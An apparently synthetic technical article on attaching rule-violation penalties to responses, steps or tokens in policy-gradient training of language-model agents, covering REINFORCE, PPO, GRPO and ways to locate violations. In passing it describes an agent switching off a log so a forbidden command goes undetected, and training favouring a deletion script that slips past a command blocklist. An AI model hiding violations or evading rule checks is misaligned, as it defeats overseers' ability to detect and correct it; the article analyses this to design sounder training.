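# Attaching rule-violation penalties to responses, steps or tokens in policy-gradient training

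## How a penalty changes a model's behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program or a person scores it, and an update shifts the model's parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Developers of language models use this method late in training, once the model can predict text well, to make it follow instructions, solve mathematical problems and carry out long tasks with tools. To discourage behaviour that a rule forbids, the trainer can subtract a penalty from the score of any attempt that includes it.

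That leaves open which part of an attempt the penalty should apply to. An attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), and the forbidden act may take up a dozen of them. The penalty can make everything the model wrote in that attempt less likely, or only the part that broke the rule. Understanding how this choice matters takes a little calculus, to show how a score changes the model's parameters.

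### The model as a policy

A language model takes the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a policy, a rule for choosing actions: the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out this correspondence in full. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a product over its tokens,

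$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$.

A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the model, which is a single response for a chatbot and a sequence of steps for an agent. Each step is one action, such as a tool call, and consists of many tokens. Between steps, the environment returns output such as a file's contents, a test result or an error. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for working out which actions earned a result, puts agent rollouts at 10 to more than 100 turns (its word for steps). It cites one software-engineering set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

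Suppose a coding agent takes 100 steps to fix a bug, reading files, running tests and editing code. At step 50 it runs a destructive command that a rule forbids, such as one that wipes a directory outside the project. It then continues as before, and by step 100 it has fixed the bug and the tests pass.

The trainer has two things to score here. One is the task reward, say 1 for a working fix and 0 otherwise. The other is the violation, meaning an event in a rollout that a stated rule forbids. If each violation costs a penalty weight $\lambda$ and the rollout $\tau$ contains $n$ of them, the score is

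$$R(\tau) = R_{\text{task}}(\tau) - \lambda\, n(\tau).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the agent in the example scores 0, the same as if it had obeyed the rule and failed to fix the bug. How often such scores occur depends on the violation rate $q$, the share of rollouts that contain a violation.

### From a score to an update

Training aims to raise the expected score over the rollouts that the model produces, $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$, where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability of rollout $\tau$. The direct way to improve $J$ is to compute its gradient and move the parameters along it. But the sum runs over every possible rollout, far too many to list. A small identity helps: since $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$, one can write $\nabla p$ as $p \nabla \log p$, and then

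$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\, \nabla p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over rollouts, and a trainer can estimate an average by sampling.

Next, unpack $\log p_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum. For an agent, $p_\theta(\tau)$ also contains the probabilities of whatever the tools returned, but those do not depend on $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and they drop out. Only the tokens that the model itself wrote remain:

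$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(\tau)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

with $s_t$ for all the text before token $t$, tool outputs included. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the same lines at more length. The algorithm is much older: Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, published it under the name REINFORCE.

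The trainer samples rollouts and scores them. For each token the model wrote, it computes the gradient of the token's log-probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the token more likely in that context. It multiplies each gradient by the score, adds up the results and moves the parameters slightly in that direction. A positive score raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it.

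Because $R(\tau)$ has no index $t$, every token in the rollout gets the same multiplier, whatever it contributed. Williams described the version of REINFORCE with one score at the end of an episode as "essentially spreading credit or blame uniformly over all past times".

Tokens with the same multiplier still change by different amounts, depending on how likely the model was to write them. A language model computes a raw number (a logit) for each candidate token and converts these numbers into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. For a token that the model was 99% sure to write, the push on the logit is 0.01 times the score. For a token it had a 30% chance of writing, the push is 0.7 times the score. Training therefore has little effect on a predictable token, such as the closing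 quotation mark of a shell command, and much more effect where the rollout could easily have gone differently.

Papers differ on what counts as an action. *Back to Basics* (2024) treats the entire response as a single action under REINFORCE, whereas PPO treats each token as one. Zhang's survey treats each token as an action for single responses and each whole turn as an action for agents. The choice affects the gradient only when different tokens have different multipliers. If one score multiplies everything, the gradient is the same either way, because the log-probability of a response or turn is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

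### Baselines and the advantage

Raw scores work poorly as multipliers for a token's gradient. If all scores are positive, the update tries to raise the probability of every sampled rollout, including the bad ones, and relies on raising the good ones more. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, the expected score, from the actual score. The difference, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse than expected the result was, and it replaces the raw score as the multiplier.

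It may look as if subtracting something from every score must change what the model learns. On average it does not:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] = b \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = b \sum_\tau \nabla p_\theta(\tau) = b\, \nabla \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

Probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and multiplying it by a constant leaves it at zero. The argument works only if $b$ is independent of the rollout whose score it offsets, given the prompt. Williams imposed that condition in 1992, and Han and Hu restate it for language models.

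In a simplified example, the coding agent makes one decision. It is equally likely to run the forbidden command or a safe alternative, and either one fixes the bug. With a task reward of 1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the forbidden command scores 0.5 and the safe one scores 1. The gradient of the sampled choice's log-probability with respect to the log-odds of the forbidden command is $+0.5$ when the agent runs that command and $-0.5$ when it runs the safe one.

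| Choice sampled | Score | Push without a baseline | Push with baseline 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden command | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 |
| Safe alternative | 1 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| Average | 0.75 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The average update is the same with or without the baseline, and it makes the forbidden command less likely. But without a baseline, a penalised rollout still has a positive score, so it makes the command *more* likely, and the update depends on the safe rollouts to correct this. With the baseline, every sample makes the command less likely. The example is unusually simple because the odds are even. Williams's theorem covers any baseline that meets the independence condition but, as he admits, gives no basis for choosing among them. A good choice of baseline reduces the noise in the update.

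A penalty discourages behaviour only if it lowers the score below the baseline. The score doesn't have to be negative for this to happen, and a negative score can still be above the baseline.

### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms dominate what follows, and for present purposes they differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO, which trains a value function alongside the policy. This is a second network, also known as a critic, that looks at the text so far and predicts the score still to come, $V(s_t)$. Because the prediction changes from token to token, each token can have its own advantage. The simplest estimate is the change in the prediction that a single token brings about,

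$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is any reward that arrives at that token. As Shen and colleagues show, if the critic is exact then $\delta_t$ equals, on average, the true advantage of the token: the expected score after choosing it, minus the expected score before the choice. PPO implementations usually blend $\delta_t$ with its successors further along the rollout, which relies less on the critic and brings in more noise.

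Suppose a critic had learned to recognise destructive commands. In the running example, with $\lambda = 1$, its prediction might stay near 1 through step 49 and drop to about 0 when the command appears at step 50. Then $\delta_t$ would be close to $-1$ at step 50 and close to zero elsewhere, even though the score only arrives at step 100. But *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics, points out that a score on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token, and that the critic is typically about as large as the policy.

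PPO also limits how far the policy moves on one batch of data. It tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the token's probability under the updated policy and under the policy that wrote it, and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

with $A_t$ for the advantage and $\epsilon$ often 0.2. For a token with a negative advantage, this means that once its probability has fallen by a fifth, that token stops contributing to the update until the trainer collects fresh rollouts.

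GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, keeps the clipping and throws out the critic. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ rollouts and uses their average score as the baseline, which is what group-relative training means. The advantage of token $t$ in rollout $i$ is

$$A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as it did under plain REINFORCE.

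If the coding agent's rollout is one of a group of four that all fix the bug, and $\lambda = 1$, the three clean rollouts score 1 and the one that breaks the rule scores 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433, so every token in the clean rollouts gets an advantage of about $+0.58$. Every token in the fourth gets about $-1.73$, including those for the file it sensibly read at step 3, the offending command at step 50 and the correct patch at step 90. Zhang also objects that, when agents are trained this way, one wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

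The comparison with peers can also cancel the penalty entirely. If the other three rollouts obey the rule but fail to fix the bug, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the scores are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. The rule-breaking rollout's advantage is then $+1.73$ on every token, including those in the forbidden command. Without the penalty, the scores would be 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantage would still be $+1.73$, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in scale.

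The group average includes the rollout's own score, which breaks the independence condition. Han and Hu show that this is harmless, leaving aside the division by the standard deviation. Using the average of the *other* rollouts as the baseline satisfies the condition exactly, and the group average gives the same update multiplied by $(G-1)/G$, a constant factor that the learning rate absorbs. In the group of four clean-or-offending fixes, the offender's advantage before division is $0 - 1 = -1$ with the average of the others and $0 - 0.75 = -0.75$ with the group average.

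GRPO calculates a response's advantage only by comparing it with other responses to the same prompt, so it tends to need many responses per prompt. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason practitioners often use far more responses per prompt with GRPO than with PPO. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens within each rollout before averaging across the group, so a token in a long rollout counts for less than one in a short rollout. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, most training libraries instead average over all tokens in the group. This changes each token's weight in the update but not the advantage, which all tokens in a rollout share. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant in which the advantage differs between tokens. A separate model scores each stage of the reasoning,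 and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own stage and all later ones. The uniform advantage therefore results from giving GRPO one score per rollout, and comparing rollouts within a group does not require it.

### Which tokens should the penalty reach?

In the running example, the obvious target for the penalty is the offending span, meaning the tokens or step that a locator identifies as breaking the rule. A locator can be a rule engine that matches commands against a list, a judge model that reads the transcript, or a trained classifier. Here it would presumably return step 50, or just the dozen tokens of the command.

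But the error may have come before the command. The agent may have written a plan to clear the directory at step 49, making the command almost certain to follow, or it may have misread a configuration file at step 12 and concluded that the directory was disposable. A penalty on the command alone does not directly discourage the plan or the misreading. Steps 51 to 100 cannot have caused the command, since it had already run, and they contain the patch that fixed the bug.

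If the penalty also pushes down the probability of those steps, the result may be collateral suppression, in which harmless behaviour becomes less likely because it appeared in penalised rollouts. But file reads and good patches also appear in clean rollouts, where they have positive advantages, so much of the misplaced penalty can cancel over enough samples.

The trainer can choose among three kinds of penalty, depending on which of the agent's tokens the penalty should make less likely. A whole-response penalty is subtracted from the rollout's single score, so it applies to all the rollout's tokens. A return-to-go penalty that enters at step 50 applies to that step and all earlier ones. A local penalty applies only to the offending span.

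## What each placement optimises

Let $c_t$ be the penalty for step $t$ of a rollout, equal to $\lambda$ if the step breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Over all $T$ steps, these penalties add up to $\lambda\, n(\tau)$, the amount the trainer subtracts from the task reward. Whole-response, return-to-go and local penalties use the same $c_t$ but differ in how many of them go into the multiplier for a given step's tokens. The last three columns of the table show the result for the coding agent that runs a forbidden command at step 50 of 100, with $\lambda = 1$.

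| Placement | Penalty in the multiplier at step $t$ | Steps 1–49 | Step 50 | Steps 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-response | $-\sum_{k=1}^{T} c_k$ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Return-to-go | $-\sum_{k=t}^{T} c_k$ | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Local | $-c_t$ | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The task reward arrives at the end of the rollout, so every token receives it under every penalty placement, and the trainer subtracts a baseline as before. If the agent broke the rule at step 50 and again at step 80, a whole-response penalty would be −2 on every step. A return-to-go penalty would be −2 up to step 50, −1 from step 51 to step 80, and 0 after that. A local penalty would be −1 at steps 50 and 80.

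A "step-level penalty" can be either a return-to-go penalty or a local one, depending on where the code applies it. If the trainer adds $-\lambda$ to the reward at step 50 before PPO computes the advantages, the result is a return-to-go penalty, because PPO's advantages include later rewards. Adding $-\lambda$ to the advantages of step 50's tokens after that computation gives a local penalty.

A whole-response penalty is equivalent to a return-to-go penalty placed on the last token. *PAMT* (2026), a paper on machine translation, rewrites ordinary GRPO as a reward on the last token. Every other token comes before that reward, so all tokens have the same return-to-go. For the coding agent, placing the penalty at step 50 instead of step 100 changes the multiplier only on the 50 steps after the command.

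### Why penalties already incurred drop out

The difference between a whole-response and a return-to-go multiplier at step $t$ is the sum of past penalties, $C_{<t} = \sum_{k<t} c_k$. Its average contribution to the gradient is zero. When the model chooses action $a_t$, the text so far, $s_t$, already determines $C_{<t}$, so it comes outside the sum over possible actions:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C_{<t}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[C_{<t}\, \nabla \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\Big] = 0.$$

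An action cannot affect penalties that the rollout has already incurred, so at each step those penalties act as a baseline and, by the same argument as before, leave the expected gradient unchanged. Shen and colleagues give the same proof for rewards in general. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) lists a rollout's total reward and the reward from the current action onwards as two valid multipliers for the same gradient.

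The result can seem wrong for the patch that the agent writes at step 90, which gets a −1 for something that happened 40 steps earlier. Suppose that after the forbidden command the agent writes a working patch with probability 0.8 and a broken one with probability 0.2. The past penalty multiplies both by −1. The derivative with respect to the working patch's logit is $+0.2$ when the agent writes the working patch and $-0.8$ when it writes the broken one, so the average push from the past penalty is

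$$0.8 \times (-1)(0.2) + 0.2 \times (-1)(-0.8) = 0.$$

Training on any single rollout with a working patch makes working patches less likely. Training on the rollouts with broken patches offsets this, but only on average.

The proof requires the penalty to be final before the later step begins. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) meets this condition because its rule engine checks only the action and the state before it. A judge model that reads the finished transcript may not meet it. If the judge excuses a deletion at step 50 because the agent restores the files at step 60, steps 51 to 60 affect the penalty, and a return-to-go penalty entered at step 50 would wrongly leave them out. A whole-response penalty is correct on average in either case, because it applies to every step that could have affected it.

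### The Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, run the same argument in the opposite direction. They suppose that each token has a true reward that nobody can observe, and that the trainer has only a score for the complete response. Their condition is that the response score is the sum of the token rewards:

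$$R(y) = \sum_t r(y_{<t},\, y_t).$$

(They also allow a discount factor, which is 1 here.) The correct multiplier for token $t$ is the expected reward from that token onwards. Adding the rewards that came before token $t$ leaves the average gradient alone, for the reason just given. The past and future rewards together make up the response score, so

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big].$$

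He et al. call this the Trajectory Policy Gradient Theorem. They conclude that REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO can follow the gradient of unobserved token-level rewards using only a response-level score. They also mention an error detector that locates the error exactly, which is close to a rule-violation penalty. The trainer can merge the detector's output into the response score or keep it at the token where the error occurred. They call the two treatments "theoretically equivalent", though they say keeping the position may help early in training.

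The score $R_{\text{task}} - \lambda n$ satisfies the condition. So does a flat penalty of $\lambda$ for one or more violations, since the whole penalty can be assigned to the first violation. But some common adjustments break the link between the response score and the step penalties. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and the trainer doesn't let the score fall below 0. A successful rollout with three violations then scores 0, the same as a successful rollout with one, although its step penalties add up to 3. Dividing the penalty by the number of steps has a similar effect, because an agent can reduce the penalty for a violation by taking more steps. In both cases the update still follows the gradient of the score that the trainer computed, but that score no longer equals the task reward minus the sum of the step penalties. Similarly, the theorem ties a judge's overall compliance mark to individual violations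 only if the mark is a sum over them.

It would be a mistake to read the title as a practical recommendation on penalties whose positions are known.

The theorem equates averages over unlimited rollouts, but a training run has only a few dozen per prompt. In proving that GRPO qualifies, He and colleagues note "an apparent margin of error" from using one sampled response instead of an average over many continuations. This error is noise, and its size can differ greatly between placements with the same average.

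### What GRPO's standard deviation changes

He and colleagues also write that normalising the advantages leaves the expected gradient unchanged, apart from something like a rescaled learning rate. That is roughly true if the trainer divides all the advantages in a large batch by a single number. GRPO instead divides the advantages in each prompt's group by that group's standard deviation, and several papers dispute the claim for this case.

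Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this division, unlike the subtraction of the mean, changes the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what the new objective is when every answer is either right or wrong. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer, GRPO with large groups climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$, so its gradient is

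$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Suppose every rollout fixes the bug and a share $q$ of them break the rule once. The penalty weight cancels in the division, and the update that lowers $q$ is scaled by $1/\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This factor is 2 for a prompt with a violation rate of 50% and about 4.6 for one with a rate of 5%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, call this a question-level difficulty bias and remove the division. The bias is milder with small groups. Bay and Yearick calculate that a group of 8 gives 93% of the large-group gradient at a violation rate of 50% but 54% at 5%, which reduces the ratio between the two prompts from 2.3 to about 1.3.

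It is less clear whether this matters. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation as an adaptive step size. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the arcsine to the plain probability, but note that a sufficiently flexible policy has the same optimum under both. Their result covers scores with two possible values, but a task reward combined with a penalty can take four. In that case, the division can also stop past penalties from cancelling.

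A group of two rollouts shows this. The first fixes the bug without breaking the rule and scores 1. In the second, the agent may already have broken the rule, which carries a penalty of 0.5, and it then writes a working or a broken patch with equal probability. The table gives the average amount by which the second rollout raises or lowers the working patch's logit.

| Second rollout | Subtract the mean only | Also divide by the standard deviation |
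|---|---|---|
| No earlier violation | +0.125 | +0.25 |
| Earlier violation | +0.125 | 0 |

When only the mean is subtracted, the earlier violation doesn't change what the agent learns about patches, as the proof requires. When the result is also divided by the standard deviation, the agent learns nothing from this rollout about which patch is better. After a violation, it scores 0.5 with a working patch and −0.5 with a broken one. Both scores are below the other rollout's 1, and in a group of two the division gives the lower-scoring rollout an advantage of −1, however large the gap. The cancellation fails because the standard deviation depends on the rollout's own final score, and therefore on the patch. The effect is weaker in larger groups, where one rollout has less influence on the standard deviation.

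The equivalence still holds in GRPO without the division or clipping. *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs* (2026) derives a multi-turn version that uses the return from each turn onwards, and its update matches the gradient of the expected return up to a factor of $(G-1)/G$.

Liu and colleagues also object to the original GRPO formula's averaging over the tokens in each rollout, because it makes training favour long wrong answers over short ones. With a whole-response penalty, this averaging would likewise favour long rule-breaking rollouts over short ones.

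### What a local penalty leaves out

A local penalty differs from the other placements even on average. The smallest example has two decisions. At step 1, the agent takes path X with probability $p_1 = 0.5$ and another path otherwise. On path X, it breaks the rule at step 2 with probability $p_2 = 0.5$, and on the other path it never breaks the rule. Each probability has its own logit.

| Rollout | Probability | Penalty | Derivative for the step-1 logit | Derivative for the step-2 logit |
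|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, then violation | 0.25 | $\lambda$ | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| X, then no violation | 0.25 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Other path | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Only the rollout with the violation is penalised. Under a whole-response or return-to-go penalty, both of its steps have the multiplier $-\lambda$, so the expected gradient on each logit is $0.25 \times (-\lambda) \times 0.5 = -0.125\lambda$. Under a local penalty, step 2 still gets $-0.125\lambda$, but step 1's multiplier and gradient are both 0, so the agent learns to behave better on path X but not whether to take it.

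The product rule shows what has gone missing. The violation rate is $q = p_1 p_2$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla q = p_1 \nabla p_2 + p_2 \nabla p_1.$$

A local penalty keeps the term $p_1 \nabla p_2$, which lowers the chance of a violation once the agent is on path X. It drops the term $p_2 \nabla p_1$, which would lower the chance of taking that path. More generally, a local penalty treats the situations the agent meets as fixed and reduces the immediate penalty in each.

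The local update in this example isn't the gradient of any score. Its step-1 component is always 0, so such a score would have to be independent of the step-1 logit. Its step-2 component would then be independent of that logit too, but it is $-\lambda p_1 p_2 (1 - p_2)$, which depends on the logit through $p_1$.

The omission matters most when the earlier choice almost determines whether the violation occurs. Suppose path X is the plan, written at step 49, to clear the directory, and the forbidden command follows the plan 99% of the time. The gradient on the plan's logit is then about $-0.25\lambda$ under a whole-response or return-to-go penalty. The gradient on the command's logit is only about $-0.005\lambda$ under any placement, because the model is nearly certain to write the command after the plan. A local penalty therefore discards about 98% of the total gradient. If the command always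 followed the plan, a local penalty would have no effect.

The steps share parameters in a language model, so penalising only the command may also change the probability of the plan. However, nothing in the update directs that change towards fewer violations.

*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write and refine GPU programs, ran into the same problem with rewards. When each turn received only its own score, training failed to reward weak early attempts that led to fast programs later. The remedy was a discounted sum of future scores. For penalties, the corresponding multiplier is

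$$-\sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} c_k,$$

which is a return-to-go penalty at $\gamma = 1$ and a local one at $\gamma = 0$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a plan one step before the violation receives 90% of the penalty, while the misread configuration file at step 12 receives about 2%. In *Kevin*, a sum with $\gamma = 0.4$ worked better than one with 0.8. That setting suits a task in which one refinement leads directly to the next, and there is little reason to expect it to suit a violation whose cause lies 38 steps back.

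Optimising the complete rollout can also miss problems in individual steps. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a run on multi-turn coding tasks, trained only on the rollout reward, in which that reward rose by 0.331 while the average step score fell by 0.097. The step scores measured quality rather than compliance with a rule, but the run shows that the two objectives can diverge in practice.

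### When a local penalty is the right choice

In the two-path example, let $v_X$ and $v_Y$ be the chances of a violation on path X and on the other path. The correct gradient on the step-1 logit is

$$-\lambda\, p_1 (1 - p_1)(v_X - v_Y).$$

If both paths lead to a violation half the time, this is 0, and the local penalty is correct. Schulman and colleagues' 2015 paper has a general form of this condition. Their response function measures how much an action changes the expected reward $l$ steps later:

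$$\chi(l;\, s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t].$$

With $r_t = -c_t$, a local penalty has the correct expected gradient if no choice changes the chance of a later violation, that is, if $\chi$ is 0 for every $l \geq 1$. A ban on a certain phrase in customer messages might nearly meet this condition, but rules about the order of actions do not.

Li and Shi's experiments include rules of that second sort, such as reading a file before changing it. Their rule engine applies $-\lambda$ only to the tokens of the offending action, so an agent that skips the read is penalised only on the tokens that make the change. They add a credit for the compliant step because they argue that a penalty shows the agent only what to avoid. This hand-specified credit also makes the earlier read more likely, which a return-to-go penalty would do automatically. In their ablations,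 the penalty did not reliably produce agents that were both successful and compliant until they added this credit and a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour.

A 4-billion-parameter model trained with the harm penalty averaged 0.66 violations per episode on TerminalBench, a benchmark of shell tasks, compared with 3.71 when trained on the outcome alone. It rarely solved the tasks in either case (about 10% and 12%, respectively). This is good evidence that a local penalty can work, but a comparison with outcome-only training cannot show whether it works better than a whole-response penalty. Li and Shi also describe their rules as outcome-neutral, meaning that breaking them doesn't decide whether the task succeeds. Whether a local penalty is correct depends instead on how earlier steps affect the violation.

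Sometimes a trainer may prefer the local penalty even though earlier steps do affect the violation rate. Suppose path X is opening a production database to look up a value. The rule permits this, and it raises the chance of completing the task by 0.3. Half the time, the agent goes on to make a forbidden change to the database. With $\lambda = 1$ on the whole response, the expected gradient on the step-1 logit is

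$$0.25 \times (0.3 - 0.5) = -0.05,$$

so the agent learns to stop opening the database. With a local penalty it is $0.25 \times 0.3 = +0.075$. The agent keeps opening the database and learns not to change it, which is probably what the trainer wanted. The whole-response gradient is correct for the agent as it currently behaves, and it would change sign once the violation rate on path X fell below 30%. By then, useful and permitted lookups may have become rare.

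Penalising each step only for its own violations can also remove an incentive to evade the rule. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent optimising only the immediate reward of each action, equivalent to using a discount factor of 0, has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control all of them. Suppose the coding agent switches off a log at step 20, and the locator therefore misses the forbidden command at step 50. A return-to-go penalty makes switching off the log more likely, because rollouts that include it incur fewer penalties. A local penalty on step 50 does not have this effect on step 20.

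The protection is only partial if the task reward still covers the entire rollout, since the agent then has other reasons to influence later steps. It also doesn't stop the agent from breaking the rule and hiding the violation in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reduce performance, because a short-sighted agent won't discover good long-term strategies from their results. An overseer has to supply the foresight by scoring how useful each action looks. They did not recommend their method for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they considered limited.

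## Finding the step or tokens that broke the rule

A whole-response penalty requires only knowing that a rollout contains a violation. A return-to-go penalty also requires the step where it occurred, and a local penalty requires the span of tokens that broke the rule. A locator can miss a violation, flag a harmless step, or point to the wrong part of a rollout that did break the rule. Rule engines are the most reliable locators. Trained token classifiers come next, then methods that use the policy's own probabilities, and then judge models, though the order of the last three depends a good deal on the rule.

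### Rule engines

A rule engine is ordinary code that runs at every step. To enforce Li and Shi's rule that an agent must read a file before changing it, the engine keeps a list of the files the agent has read and flags any step that writes to a file not on the list. The same rollout always gets the same flags. If the rule looks for a text pattern, the engine also gets the character positions of each match, which the trainer can map to tokens.

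The check takes almost no time, but the environment it depends on may be slow. In Li and Shi's theorem-proving experiments, the model generated a step in milliseconds but the proof checker took seconds to respond, which left the GPU almost idle. The obvious remedy is to run many checkers in parallel.

Somebody also has to write the rules. For one set of file-handling tasks, Li and Shi replaced their hand-written rules with three general ones, derived from the environment's error codes and from labels showing whether each tool observes, changes, verifies or ends the task. Training was almost as efficient as with the hand-written rules. This is encouraging for agents with a few well-labelled tools, but less so for an agent with a shell, because that one tool can do nearly anything.

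A rule engine makes errors when the written rule differs from the intended one. A list of forbidden commands that includes `rm -rf` will miss a Python script that deletes the same directory. Training then favours the script because it completes the task without a penalty. The same list may flag an agent for clearing its own temporary files. Comparing the protected directory before and after each step would fix both errors. A rule such as "do not mislead the customer" has no similar fix because it depends on meaning.

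### Trained token classifiers

A classifier can learn to find violations that are hard to describe in code. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains one for instruction following, where each prompt comes with a rubric, a list of requirements such as "do not include the word 'ride'". The classifier is a language model with 3 or 4 billion parameters and an extra output layer. It takes the prompt, one requirement and the response as input, and gives each response token a relevance score between 0 and 1. A high score means the token is responsible for the response meeting or breaking the requirement.

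The classifier needs examples of broken requirements to learn from. The researchers produced some by having a language model rewrite a compliant response to break one requirement with as few changes as possible. They produced others by hiding one requirement from the model that wrote the response, which then usually failed to meet it. A stronger model marked the relevant passages, following a taxonomy of requirement types, and the classifier learned to reproduce the marks.

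During reinforcement learning, a separate check determines whether the response meets each requirement, and the classifier only scores how relevant each token is to that requirement. The trainer multiplies each token's relevance by +1 if the response meets the requirement and by −1 if it doesn't. It standardises the results within the response, averages them over the requirements and adds half the average to the usual GRPO advantage. Because this combines a whole-response score with a local adjustment, it does not test a purely local penalty.

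Across three models and four benchmarks, the method beat the stronger of two response-level GRPO baselines by an average of 2.5 points on the share of prompts with every requirement met, and by 1.64 points on the share of individual requirements met. Running the classifier added 8.5% to training compute time, not counting the work of building the classifier.

The gains depend on good annotation. On IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, the trained policy scored 34.69 with the full annotation scheme and 32.99 with GRPO and no classifier. It scored only 30.95 when the annotating model simply extracted text related to each requirement, without the taxonomy. On two other benchmarks, this simpler annotation scored slightly higher than GRPO without a classifier.

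### Counterfactual replay

The policy's own probabilities can also show which tokens a rule affects. After sampling a response, the trainer computes the probability of each token twice, with the rule in the prompt and without it. The difference is

$$\Delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, \text{rule}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Suppose the model would write a word with probability 0.30, and a rule against the word lowers this to 0.03. If the word appears anyway, $\Delta_t$ at that position is $\log(0.03/0.30) \approx -2.3$. At most other positions, $\Delta_t$ is close to zero.

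*CoRT* (2026) converts these differences into bounded weights, normalises them over the response and multiplies the GRPO advantage by them. This requires one extra scoring pass over existing text, but no second model or token labels. The method beat matched response-level GRPO by an average of 4.4 points across several models and reward schemes, and was competitive with trained token classifiers.

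Those tests used instruction-following benchmarks, so they show little about agents that run commands. The gain was also smaller when Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, reran the method on medical and scientific questions. It averaged 60.7, against 60.3 for response-level training. With a second judge model scoring the same responses, the method averaged slightly less than response-level training, at 61.2 against 61.4. Zhu and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had little incentive to get the best results from this one, but their result is a reason not to expect a 4.4-point gain everywhere.

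A more serious problem for penalising violations is that the weights, as Zhu and colleagues point out, change the size of the advantage but not its sign. In the earlier group of four rollouts, where only the rule-breaking agent fixes the bug, that agent's advantage is positive on every token when $\lambda = 0.5$. If replay correctly singles out the forbidden command, the extra weight raises the command's probability more than ordinary GRPO would.

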